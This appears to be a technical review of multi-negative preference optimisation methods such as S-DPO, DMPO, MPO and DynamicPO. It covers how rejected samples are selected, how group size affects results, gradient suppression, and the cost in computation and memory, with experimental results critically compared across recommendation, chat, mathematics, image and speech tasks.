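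MPO's lead over DPO is modest. It scored 1.8 and 1.5 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a score near 17% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On Arena-Hard, MPO was 0.5 points ahead with Mistral-7B and 0.1 points behind with Llama-3-8B. W-MPO gained more on AlpacaEval 2 (3.7 and 3.2 points), but it also uses each score's distance from the mean, which DPO does not. Gupta and colleagues tuned β for MPO and stress that tuning matters for every method, yet they used the same learning rate for every loss on a given base model.

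They also compared MPO with DPO at equal training time, which is fairer than equal epochs because MPO processes more answers per prompt. MPO stayed ahead at every point they measured on a Mistral model. In another comparison, MPO trained on a quarter of the prompts had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO trained on half of them. MPO uses four answers per prompt and DPO two, so both models trained on about the same number of answers. MPO's advantage therefore doesn't come only from processing more text, although these runs still change the number of preferred answers as well as rejected ones.

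Gupta and colleagues report a much larger gap for instruction-tuned models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MPO had a length-controlled win rate of 49.0%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. But they took the DPO score from an earlier paper and trained MPO on answers they had generated and scored themselves. The 8.7-point difference combines the effects of the loss and the different training data, so it can't be used to estimate the gain over pairs.

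The DPO baseline of Feng and colleagues has a similar problem. They asked GPT-3.5 to write one unhelpful answer to each instruction and used it as DPO's rejected sample, so DPO differed from the unranked loss in the kind of rejected sample as well as the number. With OpenLlama-3B, DPO reached a win rate of 55.5%, compared with 57.6% for the unranked loss with 11 rejected samples. This gap is smaller than its standard error.

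In the online mathematics experiment of Leng and colleagues, the four group losses scored 0.9 to 1.9 points above DPO when both had the NLL term. The gain was much larger on the smaller benchmarks. The group losses averaged 3.0 points above DPO on AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23, which have only 100 problems in total, and 0.3 points above it on MATH500, Minerva and Olympiad, which have more than 1,400.

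Decoding also differed between the two sets of benchmarks. For AIME and AMC, Leng and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0 from the tokens that made up the top 70% of the probability. For the other three, they used greedy decoding. A sharper distribution would help only on the sampled benchmarks, so a lower sampling temperature might reproduce some of the advantage over DPO. Sharpening is less likely to explain the advantage over RFT, because that advantage averages 3.3 points on the benchmarks with greedy decoding.

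Leng and colleagues attribute the benefit of groups to a reduction in noise. For a given group and model, all-pairs DPO has the same expected gradient as DPO with a random pair, but without the variation from choosing the pair. In their offline runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, all-pairs DPO had smaller and steadier gradients.

If less noise fully explains the gain, DPO should catch up when it can draw more pairs from the same groups. The online comparison doesn't test this, because both methods ran for 100 steps but DPO used only two of the eight answers, while the group losses used all eight. The groups also contained extra preferred answers, so the gain can't be attributed to extra rejected samples alone. Random pairs are a weak baseline when reward scores are available. In the offline experiments, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one narrowed the gap.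 The extra computation needed to train on groups may still be acceptable online, since every method had to generate eight answers anyway, and generation used 16 of the 24 processors in these experiments.

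## Choosing the rejected samples

A developer has to decide which answers to use as rejected samples, and how many. The main sources are random catalogue items, corrupted text, other models' answers and the model's own lower-scored answers, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for the model to tell from a preferred answer. The model usually learns more from harder samples, but they are also more likely to be good answers wrongly labelled as rejected.

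### Random items and corrupted text

Random catalogue items take almost no effort to obtain, and a recommender can learn from them which items suit a user better than an arbitrary one, but most are too easy to tell apart from the preferred item. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who introduced DynamicPO in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained with 15 random titles for each preferred one. Early in training, the model gave only 6.3% of these random titles a probability at least as high as the preferred title's. Under the DMPO loss, that share rose to 7.6% while the training loss kept falling.

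Some randomly drawn items are false negatives, meaning that the user would like them but has not found them. If a user would enjoy 100 of the 1,682 films in MovieLens, three random draws include at least one of them 17% of the time, and fifteen draws do 60% of the time. Uniform drawing limits the harm from false negatives because the films that users choose more often still rank higher, as in the earlier film example.

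Corrupted text is an option when there is no catalogue. Each of the three methods that Feng and colleagues tried teaches something different:

- Cutting an answer short leaves every token before the cut unchanged. In a DPO pair, the updates on those shared tokens cancel, so the model learns only to continue at that point. It may simply learn to write longer answers.
- Resampling 15% of the tokens teaches local word choice, but a replacement word may be just as good as the original.
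- Answers to other prompts teach relevance. The rejected distribution $q$ is then the overall distribution of answers, so the optimum favours answers that are much more common for this prompt than for others. This discourages generic replies, but a model can often pass the test by matching topic words.

Feng and colleagues compared the three kinds of rejected samples in a short run with the ranked loss and four rejected samples per prompt. Shortened answers and answers to other prompts gave similar win rates, slightly above those for resampled text. The researchers consider all such samples very noisy compared with answers that the model generates itself.

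### Answers from other models and from the model itself

Rejected samples written by other models contain realistic faults. But if most preferred answers come from one model and most rejected ones from another, the trained model may reduce the loss by learning differences in formatting or phrasing instead of learning to avoid the faults. Lowering the probability of an answer that the trained model would hardly ever write also does little to change its output.

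Training against deliberately bad answers can hurt performance. When Feng and colleagues trained GPT2-XL using DPO, with unhelpful GPT-3.5 answers as the rejected samples, its win rate was 38.3%, compared with 47.1% for further SFT. They suggest that a single irrelevant answer gives the model little to learn from.

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, used real model mistakes as rejected samples. Experts in Islamic ethics and law compared answers from three models, including the one to be trained, and paired the answers they judged unacceptable with better ones they had written or edited. In a blind test on 150 new prompts, experts preferred the model trained with the project's SFT data to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements, and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding about 5,400 preference pairs had a much smaller effect. Experts preferred the resulting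 model to the SFT model in 28.0% of judgements and the SFT model in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

The model's own lower-scored answers are examples of the mistakes it makes. Pan and colleagues mixed such answers into a chat dataset without changing the average quality of the preferred answers. With 10% of the data from the model itself, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. When the preferred answers were poorer, the 10% mixture raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. With the better preferred answers, adding the model's own answers lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by about two points.

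If the preferred and rejected answers are sampled from the model in the same batch, the quality of the preferred answer also depends on the difficulty of the prompt. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) measures difficulty by the average reward of the model's sampled answers, and reports that difficult prompts contribute little to DPO training. A likely reason is that even the best sample for such a prompt is poor.

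### When a rejected answer is too close

DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, so a hard negative is more useful only because training on it lowers the probability of an answer the model might actually give. But as the two answers get closer in quality, the preference label becomes less reliable.

Suppose a judge scores each answer with a random error whose standard deviation is one point. An answer that is actually two points worse gets the higher score about 8% of the time, and one that is half a point worse does so about 36% of the time. A reversed pair pushes the model towards the worse answer, so at the start of training the average push towards the better answer falls to 84% of its full size for the two-point gap and 28% for the half-point gap.

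Selecting hard negatives can also bias the optimum even when every label is correct. In the earlier film example, users choose Waterloo Bridge 50% of the time, The Wizard of Oz 30% and Braveheart 20%. Suppose an SFT model has learned these probabilities exactly, and the developer always rejects the wrong title to which it gives the highest probability. The rejected title is then The Wizard of Oz when a user chooses Waterloo Bridge, and Waterloo Bridge when a user chooses either of the other films. Braveheart is never rejected, so the DPO loss can keep falling as the least popular film becomes increasingly likely. Choosing negatives with the current model limits this error, because Braveheart becomes a rejected title once it overtakes the others.

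Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*. Their model is not a language model but a small recommender with 1.6 million parameters that ranks 11,924 Amazon toys and games. They combined DPO with the ordinary next-item loss and compared three ways of picking one rejected item. NDCG@5 gives a user's true next item a score of 1 if the model ranks it first, 0.39 if fifth and 0 if below fifth.

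| Rejected item | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.0495 |
| Random item | 0.0491 |
| Highest-ranked wrong item | 0.0497 |
| Random choice from the 50 highest-ranked wrong items | 0.0521 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the poor result for the highest-ranked item to false negatives, since on sparse data the item that the model ranks first may well be one the user would buy. Drawing from the top 50 avoids penalising the same item repeatedly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how many rejected items were false negatives, and greater variety could help for other reasons. With 19,412 test users, each score has a standard error of at most about 0.0016, so the first three rows are indistinguishable and the last row's lead is only suggestive. Pools of 10 and 100 items did worse than a pool of 50.

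For mathematics, *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) aims for a similar middle range with a program that grades how a solution fails. The filter removes empty or nonsensical solutions from an initial set of about 600,000, then those that are completely off track, leaving about 280,000. The paper then builds roughly 10,000 pairs from these, each with a rejected solution that has a wrongness score between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one marked structural or logical fault.

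### Sampling temperature

Developers who sample rejected answers from the model can control their difficulty through the sampling temperature. A lower temperature keeps the samples closer to the model's most likely outputs, so the wrong answers are more typical of its real mistakes.

In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) borrow this idea from search engines, where a retriever learns to separate relevant documents from very similar irrelevant ones. They trained Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, with three rounds of DPO on GSM8K. The preferred answer was always a correct solution. The rejected answer was one of four kinds, ordered here from easiest to hardest to distinguish from a correct solution: a reply to an unrelated chat prompt, a solution to a different problem, a wrong solution to the same problem sampled at temperature 1, or a wrong solution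 sampled at 0.7. Accuracy rose with each step up in difficulty.

They then varied the sampling temperature for chat, where a reward model scored the samples to form pairs. Lowering the temperature improved the models down to about 1 for Mistral-7B and about 0.9 for Gemma 2 2B. Below that, results got worse because the samples became too alike to separate into good and bad ones.

The threshold can be sharp because small differences in per-token agreement compound over a long answer. If two 200-token samples agree on each next token 99% of the time, they are identical about 13% of the time. At 99.9% agreement, they are identical about 82% of the time, and an identical pair has no gradient.

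The chat experiment doesn't isolate the effect of harder negatives, because the preferred answers came from the same samples and probably also improved at lower temperatures. The GSM8K experiment isolates it better, since the preferred solution was correct in every condition. The threshold also depends on the procedure. Jin and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt in their main experiments and chose a temperature of 0.8 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, below the threshold of about 1 in the chat test.

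Keeping old samples is another way to avoid a pool of near-identical answers. When Jin and colleagues added answers from all previous rounds to the pool for Gemma 2 2B, the model's win rate rose from 66.6% to 72.5%. The length-controlled rate rose only from 55.1% to 56.0%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain.

### DynamicPO's selection rule

DynamicPO starts with random catalogue items and selects the hard ones during training. For each training example, it does the following:

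1. Compute the current model's log-probability for the preferred title and for each of the 15 rejected titles.
2. If any rejected titles are more likely than the preferred one, keep all of those and drop the rest.
3. If there are none, sort the rejected titles into three clusters by log-probability, using the k-means algorithm, and keep only the cluster with the highest average.
4. Apply the multi-negative loss, such as DMPO, to the titles that remain, with a separate β for each.

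For example, if the preferred title has a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong titles have 0.33, 0.27 and 0.05, the rule keeps only the first wrong title, even though the second is just 0.03 below the preferred one. Suppose that later in training the preferred title has 0.50 and six wrong titles have 0.20, 0.17, 0.04, 0.03, 0.002 and 0.001. None is more likely than the preferred title, so the rule clusters the wrong titles and keeps the top two. Unlike S-DPO's softmax, this rule depends on what the model would recommend.

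The rule kept 3.4 of the 15 titles on average. Hu and colleagues therefore compared it with always keeping the two, three or four most likely titles. These are the HR@1 scores with the DMPO loss on Llama2-7B:

| Rejected titles used | LastFM | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.5848 | 0.5349 |
| All 15, with adjusted β | 0.5884 | 0.5365 |
| Two most likely | 0.6452 | 0.6561 |
| Three most likely | 0.6492 | 0.6645 |
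| Four most likely | 0.6476 | 0.6594 |
| DynamicPO without step 2 | 0.6621 | 0.6644 |
| DynamicPO without step 3 | 0.6549 | 0.6594 |
| DynamicPO with fixed β | 0.6593 | 0.6678 |
| Full DynamicPO | 0.6661 | 0.6728 |

Most of the gain comes from dropping easy rejected titles. Keeping only the three most likely titles adds 6.4 points on LastFM and 13.0 on Goodreads. Full DynamicPO scores another 1.7 points higher on LastFM, but part of that comes from the adjusted β. With a fixed β, the adaptive rule beats the fixed top three by 1.0 point on LastFM and 0.3 on Goodreads, assuming the top-three runs also used a fixed β. Neither gap is clearly larger than the sampling error of these tests, so a fixed top three is a reasonable first choice for DMPO.

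Across LastFM, Goodreads and Steam, S-DPO gained 0.5 to 0.7 points from the full method, much less than MPPO, which gained 2.3 to 4.6 points. This fits with S-DPO's softmax, which already gives less weight to titles that training has made much less likely.

False negatives should be less of a problem here than with the highest-ranked item in Huang and colleagues' recommender. The most likely of 15 random titles from LastFM's catalogue of 4,606 would rank about 290th overall on average, so the random first draw usually excludes the titles the user is most likely to enjoy.

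### Rejected images

Experiments with images test whether variety can matter more than closeness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, train models that answer questions about pictures. Their method, MISP-DPO, keeps the correct text answer fixed and changes the picture, so a rejected sample is an image that the answer doesn't fit. The loss has the same form as S-DPO's with K = 3, plus a pairwise loss on text answers.

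MISP-DPO represents each image and prompt as a list of numbers and computes the difference between the correct image and each candidate. It then scores each difference using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference into a few components. Candidates score higher when the difference is large or hard to reconstruct. The method also favours images that differ from one another. Li and colleagues call the selected images hard negatives, although the method does not look for those closest to the correct image.

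The table shows the percentage of MMHal-Bench answers with invented content (lower is better) and the accuracy on HallusionBench for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Rejected images | 7B, invented content | 7B, accuracy | 3B, invented content | 3B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered by diffusion | 14.9 | 67.4 | 21.3 | 62.9 |
| Three random | 16.7 | 70.2 | 16.7 | 65.0 |
| Three most similar | 12.5 | 69.8 | 19.8 | 65.1 |
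| One cropped, one altered by diffusion, one selected | 13.5 | 70.4 | 17.7 | 64.0 |
| One altered by diffusion, two selected | 12.5 | 69.5 | 14.6 | 65.2 |
| Three selected (MISP-DPO) | 11.5 | 71.2 | 13.5 | 65.5 |

MISP-DPO came first in every column, while the most similar images were no better than random ones on two of the four measures. A very similar picture may still fit much of the text answer, which would make it a false negative. But the margins are small. Most of the invented-content rates match whole numbers of answers out of 96, so 11.5% and 12.5% differ by one answer. DPO on text pairs alone also scored 11.5% on the 7-billion-parameter model. The single-image method in the first row also used a smaller β, so comparing it with the other methods doesn't isolate the effect of using several images.

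### How much the rejected answers matter

Improving the preferred answers may help more than improving the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT. They ranked five answers to each prompt with a reward model, then trained with DPO on different pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The SFT model scored 12.7% before DPO.

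| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the preferred answer moved the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. The rejected answers closest in reward to the preferred ones gave the lowest score there, so closeness alone doesn't make a rejected answer useful. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred answers identical and made only the rejected ones worse, which raised the win rate by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

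They also compared further SFT on the best answers with DPO on the same answers paired with fresh samples from the model. On UltraFeedback, SFT reached 35.8% and DPO 37.6%, and SFT achieved 93% of DPO's gain over the starting model. The formula for the optimum suggests why the exact quality of bad answers matters little. If the preferred distribution almost never contains an answer, the ratio $p/q$ is close to zero whether that answer is common or rare among the rejected ones.

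*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reached a similar conclusion earlier by analysing the DPO update, and proposed discarding pairs with poor preferred answers during training. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue instead that rejected answers dominate the loss and make it harder to raise the probability of the preferred ones. Both can be right, because a rejected answer can strongly affect the update even if replacing it with a slightly better or worse one changes little.

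Learning from rejected samples has more advantage over SFT on the preferred answers alone when the model can already produce those answers. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already gone through large-scale SFT, and sampled 32 solutions to each problem from it. RFT on the correct solutions lowered the model's score on AIME24 by 7.5%. DPO and the other methods that also used wrong solutions all did better than RFT. In Pan and colleagues' work, by contrast, the best answers were often better than the model could write.

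In recommendation, the preferred title is the one the user chose. A developer can filter out unreliable choices but can't write a better title, so selecting the rejected titles is one of the few ways to improve the data.

### Useful steps in wrong solutions

A long solution with a wrong final answer can still contain mostly sound reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested this by applying SFT to wrong solutions, which raises their probability instead of lowering it. They built two datasets of 19,000 solutions each, with the same prompts, one with only correct final answers and one with only wrong ones, and trained Qwen2.5-14B on each.

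| Model | AIME24 (%) | AIME25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 52.8 | 39.4 |

Training on wrong solutions gave about three-quarters of the gain from training on correct ones on AIME24, and four-fifths on AIME25. Part of this gain probably comes from the style of reasoning, because the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that writes at length, checks its work and tries other approaches. The mistakes themselves may not be useful, but sequence-level losses such as DPO and S-DPO can also damage the useful reasoning around them. These losses lower the probability of a whole rejected solution, including its correct steps, unless the preferred solution contains similar steps that offset the effect.

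To address this, Yang and colleagues split wrong solutions into steps and use both a language model and a process reward model, which scores individual steps, to label each one as correct or incorrect. A step that follows from an earlier error counts as incorrect, while one that corrects the error or starts a new approach counts as correct. If both models label a step correct, training reduces the penalty on its tokens or rewards them. Their method did better than RFT and DPO on AIME24 and AIME25 with the same training data, but it requires two extra models to label every step.

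## How many rejected samples to use, and what they cost

Extra rejected samples make each update less noisy and more likely to include a hard negative, but they also take more computation and memory. The number worth using depends on the loss and the task. On one music dataset, S-DPO kept improving with up to 19 random titles as rejected samples, while DMPO got much worse with more than three. On chat and general benchmarks, most of the gain was reached with eight answers per prompt, counting both preferred and rejected answers.

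### Three losses on LastFM

Chen and colleagues trained S-DPO on LastFM with 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 random rejected titles at β = 1, and HR@1 kept rising. They stopped at 15 for lack of time and computing power. Hu and colleagues later extended the test to 19 titles and added two other losses:

| Loss | HR@1 at K = 1 | Highest HR@1 | HR@1 at K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DPO | 0.6389 | 0.6754 (K = 19) | 0.6754 |
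| MPPO | – | 0.6922 (K = 5) | 0.6649 |
| DMPO | 0.6218 | 0.6332 (K = 3) | 0.5936 |

DMPO did even worse at K = 15, scoring 0.5847, although its training loss kept falling. MPPO was still close to its peak with eight titles.

With one rejected title, S-DPO and DMPO are both ordinary DPO, so the 1.7-point difference between their scores in the first column gives an idea of the noise. Hu and colleagues also repeated their main LastFM experiments on different hardware, and the scores changed by 0.2 to 2.0 points. DMPO's rise from one title to three (1.1 points) and its partial recovery from 15 to 19 (0.9 points) could therefore be chance. Its fall of 4.9 points between three and 15 is too large to be chance, and S-DPO's gain of 3.7 points is probably real too. MPPO's decline of 2.7 points is less certain.

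The full sweep covers only LastFM, but DMPO also did badly on Goodreads with 15 rejected titles, scoring 0.5349. Chen and colleagues reported 0.6381 there for DPO with one rejected title. The two scores come from different papers, but the gap is far larger than the differences between repeated runs.

### Gradient suppression

Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to gradient suppression, in which easy rejected titles dominate the update at the expense of hard ones. In their runs with 15 rejected titles per prompt, the model at first failed to rank 6.3% of them below the preferred title, or about one per prompt. DMPO weights all 15 equally, so about 14/15 of its downward push goes to easy titles, which the model already ranks below the preferred one.

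As in the earlier worked example, this push can lower the DMPO loss without improving accuracy much. The share of unresolved titles rose to 7.6%, which is consistent with this.

Accuracy falls as K grows because of how DMPO's loss combines the rejected titles. With K = 1, each rejected title has its own weight, which is small for an easy title and large for a hard one. With larger K, all K titles share one weight based on their average, so the easy titles also reduce the push against a hard one. The abundance of easy titles can't by itself explain the fall, because random draws contain the same proportion of them at K = 1 as at K = 15.

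Suppose that one of 15 wrong titles, the hard one, has the same implicit reward as the preferred title, and the other 14 have rewards 3 lower. The table shows the average push per prompt against the hard title, before multiplication by β, and the hard title's share of the total downward push. For K = 1 and K = 3, the figures are averages over random draws from the 15.

| Loss | Push on the hard title | Share of the total push |
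|---|---|---|
| DPO, K = 1 | 0.033 | 43% |
| DMPO, K = 3 | 0.008 | 13% |
| DMPO, K = 15 | 0.004 | 7% |
| S-DPO, K = 3 | 0.095 | 46% |
| S-DPO, K = 15 | 0.371 | 59% |

As K rises, the hard title gets a smaller share of the gradient under DMPO and a larger one under S-DPO, which matches the direction of the two curves on LastFM. An optimiser such as Adam can make up for a smaller overall gradient, but not for the hard title's smaller share of it.

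S-DPO's shares start out equal, so it has this advantage only after training has separated the implicit rewards. DMPO's ideal optimum also moves with K, but at β = 1 it moves towards the most popular titles, so this shift is no reason to expect lower accuracy.

MPPO needs a different explanation, because it already pushes harder against titles with a higher probability per token. If Hu and colleagues used the merged version of the loss, one likely cause is the factor K inside its sigmoid. Suppose every title has five tokens, the preferred title and one rejected title each have a probability of 0.30, and the other rejected titles have 0.02 each. The outer weight is then 0.21 with five rejected titles but only 0.01 with 15. With 15, the prompt contributes almost nothing to the update, even though the model still gives one rejected title the same probability as the preferred one.

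Further results from Hu and colleagues support the explanation for DMPO. Late in training, the preferred title's implicit reward exceeded that of every rejected title 42.8% of the time with DMPO and 70.5% with DynamicPO, which drops the easy titles. At K = 19, DynamicPO also raised HR@1 from 0.5936 to 0.6854 for DMPO and from 0.6649 to 0.7010 for MPPO, but only from 0.6754 to 0.6842 for S-DPO.

Using fewer titles helps DMPO even without choosing the hard ones. It scored 0.5847 with 15 random titles, 0.6332 with three random titles and 0.6492 with the three most likely of 15. About three-quarters of the improvement came from using fewer titles, and the rest is no larger than the differences between repeated runs. A stricter test of gradient suppression would track the share of unresolved titles under S-DPO and under DMPO with K = 3. If that share rose just as much in those runs, it couldn't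 explain DMPO's decline.

The 6.3% figure may also explain why S-DPO gains slowly from extra titles. If each random title has a 6.3% chance of being unresolved, independently of the others, a set of K titles contains at least one unresolved title with probability $1-0.937^K$. This is 6% for K = 1, 18% for K = 3, 41% for K = 8, 62% for K = 15 and 71% for K = 19. These chances are somewhat too high, because unresolved titles probably cluster in difficult prompts. Larger sets also contain more false negatives, which the softmax treats the same as useful hard negatives.

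### Larger groups in chat and mathematics

Outside recommender systems, experiments usually increase the numbers of preferred and rejected answers together. Leng and colleagues varied the group size for their 7-billion-parameter model, with equal numbers of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows average scores over 15 benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following. All runs include the NLL term, and the margin loss is DMPO extended to several preferred answers. With one preferred and one rejected answer, every loss reduces to DPO.

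| Answers per prompt | Margin, β = 15 | MPO, β = 5 | All-pairs, β = 2 | Averaged S-DPO, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.3 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |

Eight answers give most of the gain. Going from eight to 16 raises the score by 0.3 points for all-pairs DPO and 0.8 for MPO, but lowers it by 0.9 for averaged S-DPO. Leng and colleagues suggest that further comparisons bring diminishing returns and more noise.

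The margin loss gains the most, but it was run at β = 15, which was the best setting for 16 answers and works poorly for small groups. DPO with two answers already reaches 48.5 at β = 2. About a third of the margin loss's rise between four and eight answers also comes from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its BBH score jumped from 50.3 to 71.9, possibly because the model changed how it formats its answers. The all-pairs and averaged S-DPO columns show the effect of group size more cleanly, because β = 2 works well at every size and BBH changes little.

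Choosing the pair better gives part of the same gain. DPO scored 48.5 with random pairs. When Leng and colleagues instead paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one, DPO scored 50.5, about the same as a group of four.

Gupta and colleagues also found steady gains on AlpacaEval 2 as they went from two to eight answers per prompt. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MPO on its own answers. They attribute the gains to the additional suboptimal answers, but a larger pool usually gives MPO more preferred answers too.

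### Extra rejected answers or extra preferred ones

The recommendation sweeps isolate the effect of rejected samples, because each prompt keeps its single preferred title. The sweeps for chat and general benchmarks don't isolate it, and other evidence from chat suggests that extra rejected answers alone do little. In the earlier comparison by Gupta and colleagues, one preferred and three rejected answers mostly gave lower win rates than a single pair. MPO, which can prefer more than one of the four answers, had higher win rates throughout than the version with one preferred answer and three rejected ones.

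Gupta and colleagues also prove that "alignment bias" shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of preferred answers per prompt. This bias is the gap between the average qualities of the sampled preferred answers and those of all acceptable answers. Four times as many preferred answers would halve it. Because this is the usual sampling error of an average, the result supports collecting more preferred answers but gives no reason to add rejected ones.

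More preferred answers also give the model more text to train on through the NLL term. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain Leng and colleagues found, since RFT on the eight preferred answers alone averaged only 42.7, well below DPO with a single random pair. A direct test would fix the number of preferred answers at, say, four and train with one, four and eight rejected ones, then fix the number of rejected answers and vary the number of preferred ones.

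### Images and speech

Li and colleagues tested MISP-DPO on models that answer questions about pictures, varying only the number of rejected images. Three worked best. One or two gave weaker results, and five lowered accuracy on HallusionBench. They attribute the drop to redundant or low-quality images. This is plausible because their method picks images one at a time, best first, so the fourth and fifth would usually be less useful than the first three. A developer who selects rejected samples by rank should expect the same trade-off, but with random draws the fifteenth sample is on average as good as the first.

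Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-LiPO*, used five recordings of the same words per prompt to teach a text-to-speech model how strongly to express an emotion. The recording with the right emotion and intensity ranks first, followed by two with the wrong intensity, a neutral one and one with the wrong emotion. Training on the full ranking gave 27.6% and 39.5% on the two measures of emotion recall, compared with 26.9% and 37.2% for the best pairwise baseline. The extra recordings may not be the only cause of the gain, because the ranking also shows which intensities are closest to the target.

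### Group size when the model generates the answers

In online training, group size also determines how many prompts are usable. If an answer key marks the answers, a problem provides a comparison only when the group contains both right and wrong ones. For a model that solves a problem with probability $s$ on each attempt, a group of $G$ answers does so with probability

$$1-s^G-(1-s)^G$$

Take problems that the model solves 10% of the time, and a budget of 16 generated answers. The developer could sample two answers to each of eight problems, eight to each of two, or all 16 to one:

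| Group size | Problems with a usable comparison | Answers used in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 13.0 |

Groups of two cover the most problems but waste over 80% of the answers. If half of the model's attempts are correct, groups of two give four usable problems and waste only half of the answers. Small groups therefore make most sense when problems are plentiful and moderately difficult, and larger groups when correct answers are rare or problems are scarce. Leng and colleagues used eight answers per problem throughout their online experiment, so it doesn't show whether fewer would have worked as well.

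### Computation and memory

With K rejected answers per prompt, S-DPO processes K + 1 answers. K separate DPO pairs require 2K, because the model processes the preferred answer again for each pair. With K = 15, that is 16 answers instead of 30. The saving comes from processing the preferred answer only once, not from the softmax, although Chen and colleagues count it as an advantage of S-DPO. All-pairs DPO also needs only K + 1 answers if the program computes each answer's probability once and reuses it.

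Processing each answer once, rather than once per pair, avoids much more repeated work when there are several preferred answers. With eight preferred and eight rejected answers, processing all 64 pairs separately means processing 128 answers instead of 16.

S-DPO needs about twice as much computation as single-pair DPO at K = 3 and eight times as much at K = 15. Hu and colleagues report that DMPO with 15 rejected titles took an average of 62.6 A100 GPU-hours, or nearly 16 hours on four GPUs. If GPU time is proportional to the number of answers, K = 3 would take about a quarter as long. DynamicPO's selection step added only 0.85% to the training time.

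Two changes can reduce this computation. The reference model is frozen, so with a fixed dataset a developer can compute its probabilities once and store them. The developer can also process each prompt once for all its titles, keeping the titles from attending to one another. This helps because recommendation prompts are much longer than the titles. With a 300-token prompt and 16 titles of five tokens each, processing the prompt once takes 380 tokens in total, while processing each title separately takes 4,880.

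Memory is often the tighter limit. To compute gradients, a program stores activations, the intermediate values from the forward pass, until the backward pass has used them. In a loss such as S-DPO, the gradient for one answer depends on the implicit rewards of all the others, so a straightforward program keeps the activations of the whole group at once. Memory use should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of answers, although Leng and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. Even proportional growth is enough to exhaust a GPU when answers are thousands of tokens long.

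### Exact gradients in two passes

Leng and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the comparison from the backward pass. For each batch, their method works as follows:

1. Run the current model on every answer without storing activations. Combine the resulting log-probabilities with those of the reference model to get each answer's implicit reward, $u_i$.
2. Calculate how much the loss would change with a small change in each implicit reward. This gives one coefficient per answer, $c_i=\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial u_i$, which stays fixed for the rest of the step.
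3. Run the model on the answers again, a few at a time, this time storing activations. For each answer, compute the gradient of $c_i\,u_i(\theta)$, add it to a running total and free the memory.
4. When all the answers are done, update the parameters once.

The total equals the gradient of the original loss because of the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i}\,\nabla_\theta u_i=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\nabla_\theta u_i$$

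An answer's contribution to the gradient depends on the other answers only through its coefficient. In the earlier worked example, the preferred answer has an implicit reward of 0.5 and the rejected ones have 1.0, 0.0 and −2.0. Under S-DPO, the coefficients are −0.700 for the preferred answer and 0.494, 0.182 and 0.025 for the rejected ones. Gradient descent raises the rewards of answers with negative coefficients and lowers those of answers with positive coefficients.

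The equality holds only at the parameters that produced the coefficients, so the program must recompute them after every update. Any random element, such as dropout (which switches off some of the network's units during training), must also be off or identical in both passes. Optimisers such as AdamW use only first-order gradients and so work as usual. Methods that need second derivatives may behave differently, because the sum $\sum_i c_iu_i$ is linear in the implicit rewards and the original loss is not. The sum also doesn't measure training progress. In the example it is 0.095, while the S-DPO loss is 1.205. A developer should therefore record the original loss, which the first pass provides with almost no extra computation.

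Leng and colleagues compared three versions of all-pairs DPO on one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. The first processed the group jointly and often ran out of memory with large groups or long answers. The second processed the pairs one by one, which kept memory use stable but took much longer as the group grew. The third used two passes, which kept memory use nearly constant and was only modestly slower than joint processing.

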